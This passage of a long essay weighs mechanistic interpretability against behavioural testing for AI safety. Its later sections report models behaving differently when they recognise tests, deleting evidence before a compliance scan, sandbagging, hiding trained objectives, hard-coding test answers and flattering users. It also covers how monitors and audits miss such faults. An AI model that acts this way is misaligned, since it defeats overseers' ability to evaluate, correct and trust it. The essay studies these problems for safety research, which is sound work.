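The angle w is k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the score is 1 only if c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. This network uses five. The table shows how three candidate answers to 100 + 50 score at each frequency. For simplicity, the totals weight all five equally.

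| Frequency k | Score for 37 (correct) | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, nearly 1. But it scores poorly at frequencies 35 and 52, so its total is far below the total for 37.

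Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network and measuring its error. The error rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs. It fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five, so the rest had apparently been adding to the error. The output weights use ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Erasing those ten raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

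The network suddenly began getting unseen pairs right after about 10,000 rounds of training, a change known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to track the five frequencies during training, and saw the circular method begin to form after about 1,400 rounds, when scores on unseen pairs were still poor. But they couldn't predict when the scores would jump.

So a network with 227,000 weights can have an explanation that fits on a page. But modular addition was a favourable case, because it has a short rule that people already knew, and nobody knows such a rule for telling cats from dogs.

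### Disputes about the adding network

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, but researchers have argued about that claim since. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that the original account identified the waves entering and leaving the MLP but did not show how the units turned the input waves into the output waves.

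Yip and colleagues filled this gap for similar networks that add modulo 59. Units that share a frequency differ mainly in their phase, the point on the circle where each responds most strongly, and the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the units' outputs is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is two-thirds of the cosine the network needs. Yip and colleagues calculated it by treating the layer as if it had infinitely many units, much as physicists treat a gas. This works because units that share a frequency are nearly interchangeable.

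They also proposed a way to measure understanding. Anyone can check the layer, without understanding it, by running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Their explanation let them put a limit on the layer's error without running the pairs, so a shortcut exists for at least this layer.

Researchers also disagree about whether similar networks use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the settings could produce a method they called the pizza instead of the clock method that Nanda and colleagues had described. A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. The network can therefore learn that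 midpoints on the line from 3 to 9 mean 6.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

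If tiny networks learn different algorithms for the same sums, researchers have less hope of finding general explanations for large ones. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both algorithms are versions of one strategy. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 possibilities, and if it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of near neighbours on its own circle, and only the right answer is in every group. Since each frequency removes many candidates, a network needs few frequencies even when the numbers are large.

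Later that year, much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same disc-shaped pattern of activity in both. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the most famous explanation in the field is wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. They still accept that the network puts numbers on circles at a few frequencies.

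Researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, and so appeared much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these researchers had chosen the wrong mathematics, because the network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with logarithms. For example, modulo 7, you can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6. When researchers describe the network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies matter.

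Researchers have spent three years correcting explanations of a one-layer network, which suggests that a large model is unlikely to be explained soon. But the corrections also give some reason to think that explanations exist. The later accounts are mostly more general than the earlier ones, and the multiplying network turned out to have a simple explanation after seeming not to have one.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

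Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, which requires knowing the answer and finding the letter that goes with it. A version with 7 billion weights did slightly better than chance when they scored it on the text of the answers, but no better than chance on the letters. The large version got 68 per cent of the letters right. The researchers investigated only how the model matches answers to letters, not how it knows the answers.

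Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with an MLP and 64 attention heads, for a total of 5,200 components. The heads are separate parts of the attention step, and each can move different information. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80 per cent of the total. To test this, they took two questions with different answers, such as B and D. While the model processed the question whose answer was B, they replaced the outputs of the 45 components with their outputs from the question whose answer was D. The model then mostly answered D.

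Some of these components, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the earlier labels and copy the right one. To choose a label, these heads use a part of the activations that fits into only three dimensions. In the clearest case, the four labels sit at the corners of a tetrahedron.

This suggested that the heads work with positions in a list, so that B means "second item". Lieberum and colleagues checked by relabelling the answers. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. The researchers concluded that the heads use a fairly general representation of list position mixed with something specific to A, B, C and D.

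Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as evidence against mechanistic interpretability, because it took months of intensive work and the explanation broke down when the format changed slightly. That criticism is fair, and the study covered only the last stage of a narrow skill. But the study also weakens their argument about size. The methods found 45 important components among 5,200 without much trouble, even though the model had about 300,000 times as many weights as the adding network. The difficulty was saying exactly what the components do, and that might be just as hard in a much smaller model.

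### Circuit tracing and reconstruction error

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, explains a model's response to one prompt at a time. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs that works with features instead of single units. They then graph which features activated which others in producing the answer, correcting for the substitute's errors. To test the graph, they suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

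When one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59, for instance, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. A person can easily follow this explanation, although nobody could explain the whole model in the same way.

Anthropic's researchers reported in the online publication Transformer Circuits Thread that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlighted were successes. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They also acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from their tools rather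 than the model.

Working out how a network processes one short prompt took a few hours. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, and they would be a tiny sample of what people ask.

Part of the missing computation is reconstruction error, the difference between a model's real activations and the version a sparse autoencoder builds from features. In June 2024 OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features captured a great deal but lost some of what GPT-4 had gained from the extra computing power.

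The Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". The team also found the error hard to interpret, because nobody knows how small it must be for an explanation to count as good. The leftover part could be noise, as most of the other frequencies in the adding network seem to have been, or it could contain the handling of rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. The team would rather judge autoencoders by how well they perform on practical tasks. That is a sensible way to choose tools, but it doesn't reveal what the leftover part contains.

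### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

When a method fails to explain a network, there may be no explanation people can grasp, or the method may have missed one. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how easily a method can miss an explanation that exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers designed the chip and know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against its known workings.

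Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502 microprocessor and treated three video games as its behaviours. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games from starting. Each of these transistors does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need when the others didn't. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some of them were specifically for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations between transistors and for overall patterns of activity. They found plenty of structure, but it would not have let them work out how the chip processes information.

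The study is a warning to interpretability researchers, who also switch parts off and look for parts that respond to particular things. A component that matters only for multiple-choice questions may have a more general function. The study also undermines the argument that networks must be inexplicable because people have failed to explain them, since these methods failed on a chip that engineers understand completely. Lillicrap and Kording later suggested studying trained networks in a similar way.

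The comparison with the chip has limits. The chip's designers gave it registers, an arithmetic unit and other clear divisions, so it had an explanation people could grasp, even if researchers failed to find it. Nobody designed a trained network's computation that way, so it may have no such explanation. Interpretability researchers can also do more than switch parts off. Lieberum and colleagues transferred a model's activity from one question to another and changed the answer in the direction they had predicted, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the model fails when a part is switched off.

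### Networks with few connections

Developers could also train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. Each unit in such a model connects to only a few others, so what passes between them is easier to follow.

They then removed everything a model didn't need for one simple task and examined the circuit that remained. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit first detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention head then finds that mark and copies its type. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed equally well.

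This result partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, because it shows that some of the tangle inside a network comes from training a network in which everything can connect to everything else, rather than from the task itself. But the OpenAI researchers estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they hadn't managed to keep larger models as easy to interpret. The Google DeepMind team saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

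The tasks, such as modular addition, were also easy and had short rules. It would be more impressive to find a small circuit for a task that people can't already program a computer to do.

### What would settle the question

People who think large networks have graspable explanations could prove it one ability at a time. Suppose researchers write 20 pages on how a current model answers multiple-choice questions. Sceptics then choose unusual tests, such as the labels 1, 2, C and D, which Lieberum and colleagues thought would be hard to predict from their account. One group of people predicts the model's answers from the 20 pages, and another from a list of its past answers. If the first group does much better, the explanation contains something true that people can use. Researchers could also turn the explanation into ordinary code, replace the components it describes with that code, and check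 whether the model still works.

Proving that a network has no explanation people can grasp would be harder. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that people might look for ways to prove it, but there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of something. A proof would therefore probably rule out only certain kinds of explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows why that matters, since the multiplying network had no simple description in one kind of mathematics but had one in another.

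Sceptics could still build a strong case from experiments. Suppose that 10 pages of explanation let people predict 80 per cent of a model's answers in new situations, 100 pages 85 per cent, and 1,000 pages 87 per cent. If explanations by different methods all levelled off like this, even for networks designed to be easy to interpret, it would be reasonable to conclude that the rest is too messy for people to grasp.

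Whether a trained network has an explanation people can grasp may well depend on which ability is being explained. A model's way of choosing a letter could have a short explanation, while its knowledge of balloons might be little more than a long list of facts. AI researchers could then have a duty to explain the first but not to find a short explanation of the second.

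## Whether tests of behaviour can replace knowledge of internals

If testing gives as much assurance of safety as an explanation of how a network computes would, a developer who cares only about safety does not need the explanation, even when an understandable one exists. Two networks can give the same outputs on every test and still differ on other inputs, but in practice this matters only if someone later uses one of those inputs. The value of testing therefore depends on how many tests people run and how closely those tests resemble real use.

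### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than 0.03 per cent of the time. A rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. That may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it deletes a company's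 records.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic ran some tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail. In explaining why it had withheld the full results, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the company said that the tests were many similar variants of only three scenarios. In the worst case, a thousand variants of three scenarios provide no more evidence than three tests, and three tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

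The rule also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic withheld the results mainly because it didn't trust the model's behaviour to be representative, since the model's outputs had often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, 10,000 tests will still produce about 100 failures, so the developer will underestimate the problem but will know that there is one. If it recognises 99.99 per cent of tests, it has about a 95 per cent chance of passing all 10,000. The developer will then conclude that it fails less than 0.03 per cent of the time, when the true rate in use is 5 per cent. A model therefore has to recognise tests almost perfectly to hide a common fault, but it can hide a rare fault with less reliable recognition.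 More tests of the same kind would give the developer a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, not of the rate in use.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish the two, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

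### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure how much this recognition matters. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to act against its developer's intentions. In one, the model had been sharing a company's secrets and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The model did not misbehave in any of the scenarios, but over 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

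The researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". They obtained four more from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a prompt announcing a fictional scenario and a prompt announcing a real one. They steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn and reran the scenarios.

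Every one of these interventions made the model mention tests less often. Most left the rate of misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the most effective raised it to 8 or 9 per cent. As a control, the researchers steered the model equally strongly away from ten random features. This produced no misbehaviour, so the result isn't simply an effect of disturbing the model's activations.

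The 8 per cent figure, which people tend to remember, is one of the highest results from 14 attempts on the same 100 scenarios. Even taken alone, 8 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 15 per cent. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. The original score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because 100 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

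The directions may also represent more than recognition of tests. If one of them mixed "this is a test" with "behave ethically", suppressing it would make the model behave worse by directly suppressing ethical behaviour. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompts used to find the directions didn't mention good or bad conduct. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the steered model deleted the files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

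To find out whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Recognising a test therefore probably has some influence on behaviour even without steering, but these features explain little of the variation between responses.

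The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model's output described every one as a test, and suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the output mentioned tests only 10 per cent of the time, and suppression produced no misbehaviour. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model complied more readily with harmful instructions but didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

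The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in 8 per cent of real situations, or that it was deceiving its testers. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. Even with recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios.

Outside observers disagreed about how much to worry. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, said it couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to recognising tests (Fortune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, replied that the model had also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use. Both can be right, since Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for only part of the good behaviour.

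The researchers needed access to internals to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested, but they learned the effect of that recognition by watching what the model did. Anthropic adds that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests wouldn't be enough, because developers also need to watch it in realistic situations. If developers could make tests that no model recognised, they would have much less need to suppress recognition.

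### The search for a hidden objective

To compare testing with the study of internals, researchers need a model with a known fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to grade a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do whatever it predicted reward models would grade highly, even if users wouldn't want it, and to hide this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it.

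Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit revealing answers.

The game can't separate the value of access to internals from the value of the training data, because the fourth team had neither. The control group was also only one team. If access to internals raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need roughly 400 independent audits with access and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

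Recruiting that many experts is hard, and once they have played the game they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents play it. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often became fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

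Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. In one run, an agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by talking to the model. But the researchers developed and evaluated their agents on the same game, so the agents might do worse at finding other faults.

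### Later games with less favourable results

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game run by Britain's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests to hide their abilities, and another team tried to work out which ones. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading the models' answers didn't help, because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate weaker models very closely. Asking the models to admit to sandbagging didn't work reliably either.

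Probes did better at first. Then the first team gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false alarms and made the second team lose confidence in its probes. With these methods, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary with added commentary. It classified two correctly after it was allowed to train the models further.

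Further training did defeat the sandbagging itself, and a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance in every case. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It also requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, which complicates the case for both sides.

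Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone.

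The most successful tools didn't use internals. In the best one, a separate AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Outside the usual chat format, the model might reveal things it had learned to hide in conversation. This tool raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on those with the strongest training against confession.

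One explanation is that the agent used the evidence badly. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues based the agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and expect stronger agents to narrow such gaps. Their results are good evidence of what an automated auditor gains from today's tools, but weaker evidence of what an expert could learn from the same activations.

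In many of these comparisons, an interpretability tool may seem to reveal something that the auditor could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a secret rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

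When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as using any interpretability tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, the best tools raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These were fairly simple tools that estimate how much each part of the input influences the answer. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly reflected the content of the ten facts rather than which ones decided the answer.

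The paper also proves a limit on how much internals can help a perfect auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is how much information the internal evidence adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the auditor already knows from the tests and the model's explanations. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no gain. So whether internals are worth studying depends partly on how good the tests already are.

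In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace suggested in *How to train your model organism* that damage to the test models might have distorted such results. They retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by a gentler method. The original models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and the retrained models mostly recovered it. One interpretability tool, which reads a provisional answer from the activations partway through the network, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

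This is only a correlation, but it gives a reason not to dismiss interpretability because of its poor scores. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues found that teaching a model its hidden behaviour through invented documents can leave obvious traces in its activations, which would make interpretability tools look better than they are.

### Faults that people notice

All these games involve behaviours that someone has hidden, but many real faults are easy to see. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI fixed without any known use of the model's internals. He thinks this is typical, and that the gains in AI safety up to August 2025 had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. He still had no success story from interpretability.

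The case is stronger evidence for monitoring behaviour after release than for testing it beforehand. OpenAI later admitted that its evaluations had looked good and that it had no specific test for sycophancy. Users noticed the problem within days, and the company withdrew the update. Monitoring worked because the fault appeared often, anyone could recognise it, and OpenAI could undo the change before it did too much damage. It would work less well for a model that sabotages one important project a year.

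Sheshadri and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and interpretability tools didn't help. The agent found it after a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation and the model began inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

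### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text requires no access to activations, but it may reveal intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out. The text is therefore a third source of evidence, between testing and the study of internals.

In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda called this text very convenient but fragile. He had worked on a study that found it could mislead. A model would sometimes answer yes both when asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse. Each time, it wrote an argument for its answer without mentioning the influence of word order.

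Nanda thinks that expecting a model's written reasoning to describe every influence on its answer is too high a standard. He would rather ask whether a model could do something harmful, such as sabotaging a program, without writing anything that revealed it. A model can probably choose one word over another without writing down why. But it may need to write down intermediate steps to plan a long series of changes to a program, at least if the task is near the limit of its ability. Written reasoning should therefore be better evidence about complicated plans than about quick choices.

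In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment's scenario about deleting evidence, the model refused without intervention and never mentioned a test. Suppressing a direction connected with testing still changed the outcome, so recognising the test may have affected the model's behaviour without appearing in the text. Someone who read only the response would have had no reason to suspect this. Anthropic says in the same system card that it lacks good methods for deciding how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

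Written reasoning could also become less reliable evidence as models change. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write harmless text without changing its plans. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in activations and write less of it down. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This weakens any argument that developers can ignore internals because models will keep writing out their reasoning in English.

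### Nanda's doubts about both methods

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that people who favour interpretability over testing hold testing to a strict standard but forget to apply it to interpretability. They reason that a model might behave well only in tests, and that its activations should be harder to fake than its answers. Nanda himself used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

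His objection is partly technical, since features overlap in the activations and even the best tools reconstruct those activations with errors. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers understand 99 per cent of a model and find no deception, they still can't infer that the remaining 1 per cent is harmless, because the deception may be there.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by running only that part. Another reader doubted that any explanation so far had covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. In a separate reply, a commenter worried that harmful behaviour might emerge from many small mechanisms that each look sensible.

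Nanda concludes that, without a major breakthrough, neither testing nor interpretability is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He admits that he isn't very confident in this forecast about future research. He still wants developers to use interpretability because it may catch problems that other methods miss.

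It is important to know whether behavioural tests and methods that read activations fail in the same cases. Evidence from activations is especially valuable when a model recognises a test but writes nothing suspicious, even if that evidence is less accurate on average, because leaving the test unmentioned doesn't remove the recognition from the model's activations.

Nanda also describes ways to make tests harder to fool. Developers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have already concluded that the situation is real, or they could question many copies of a model separately and look for contradictions. Editing the reasoning is an alternative to Anthropic's suppression of features that aims for the same result through text alone. If it works as well, the most persuasive example of a safety experiment that needs access to internals could be done without that access.

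A reader of Nanda's post warned that such tricks may work better in research than in practice. AI companies work hard to make their products sound friendly and trustworthy, while the makers of experimental models mostly don't. A commercial model's outputs might therefore be less informative than an experimental model's, and its internals relatively more informative.

### What would settle the matter

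Researchers could start, at little expense, by comparing Nanda's text-editing idea with feature suppression on the same model and scenarios. They would have to check that both methods reduced the model's recognition of tests equally and left its reasoning intact. If both revealed the same misbehaviour, it would also be less likely that suppressing features had caused it.

A larger trial would randomly assign auditors to two groups with the same time and budget. One group would get prompts, written reasoning and training data, and the other would get all of these plus the weights and activations. This would separate the effect of access to internals from the effect of access to training data, which were mixed together in the hidden-objective game because one team lacked both the weights and the training data. The auditors should include experts and strong AI agents, so that a poor result isn't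 just due to a lack of skill with the tools.

A trial of auditing should include harmless models, because otherwise an auditor could find every faulty model by accusing all of them. Researchers should create the faults by several training methods and check that the models remain as capable as ordinary ones. Some of the faults should appear only outside tests. Anthropic has trained models that sabotage work mainly when its own staff use them, and has asked a human auditor with an AI assistant to pick out three such models from a set of five. But it didn't train those models to evade the audit, so a convincing trial would need models that are harder to detect.

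Average scores wouldn't be enough to judge the result. The group with access to internals might find fewer faults overall, as Sheshadri and colleagues' agent sometimes did, and still be the only group to find faults that never appear in tests. In that case, testing couldn't replace the study of internals. If well-equipped testers repeatedly found everything the other group found, developers would have little reason to study internals for safety, at least for models like those in the trial.

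Planted faults may still differ from those that arise by accident. To find out, auditors in both groups could write down what they expect to go wrong with a real model before its release, and researchers could compare those predictions with users' reports a year later. GPT-4o would have been a good candidate because nobody had planted its sycophancy and OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

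## What the study of internals has yielded so far

Safety audits have so far given mixed evidence on whether access to internals helps. People have also studied internals to build better networks and to learn about the world. In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Three months later Potts, replying to sceptics in general, listed improvements that he credited to interpretability and said the list could be very long.

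Hendrycks and Hiscott asked whether findings about the insides of networks had held up over time, whereas Potts asked whether analysis had helped anyone build a better network. Both lists are selective, and the original papers mostly support weaker claims than the ones listed.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Saliency maps, such as heat maps laid over X-rays, highlight what seems to have influenced a network. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers who set layers of a network to random values found that these maps barely changed.

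Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and redrew the maps after each stage. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learning disappears. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. Such a map can easily fool people because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird".

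Other methods passed, including the simplest, which maps the gradient, or how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny network that computes 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1), and scrambling the weights to −2 and 5 changes it to (−2, 5). In the experiment, the gradient maps also changed, as did those of a method called GradCAM. Adebayo and colleagues got a similar result when they trained networks on shuffled labels. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's summary is right about some saliency maps but too broad. Even the verdict on Guided Backpropagation may depend partly on the images, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which that method did as well as the plain gradient.

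Saliency maps don't identify the parts of a network or the steps it takes, so their failures say little about mechanistic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an image that strongly activates a unit. They illustrate this with a picture from a study by Judy Borowski and colleagues, who asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more. People who had seen generated images were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The simpler method of showing people real photographs that activated the unit worked better, with 92 per cent correct.

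### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of single units in BERT, an early language model. They fed it sentences from different sources and, for each source, read the ten that activated a unit most strongly. The top sentences for unit 221 had a different theme in each source: the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, events on particular dates in Wikipedia, and characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels.

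The problem was general. Two people read the sentences that most activated each of 25 units and agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random sentences. But they also agreed in 82 per cent of cases when random directions in the activations replaced the units. Across four collections of text, units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along any direction are probably close together, and so have something in common. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. They found some directions along which the frequency of certain words rose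 or fell steadily in more than one collection, so they didn't conclude that BERT's activations are meaningless.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' result on unit 221 is the most damaging item on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list, because it casts doubt on a method researchers still use. People who label the features of a sparse autoencoder also often start from the texts that activate each feature most. Their labels are more reliable if they then change a feature and correctly predict the effect, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not try.

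### A simple probe against sparse autoencoders

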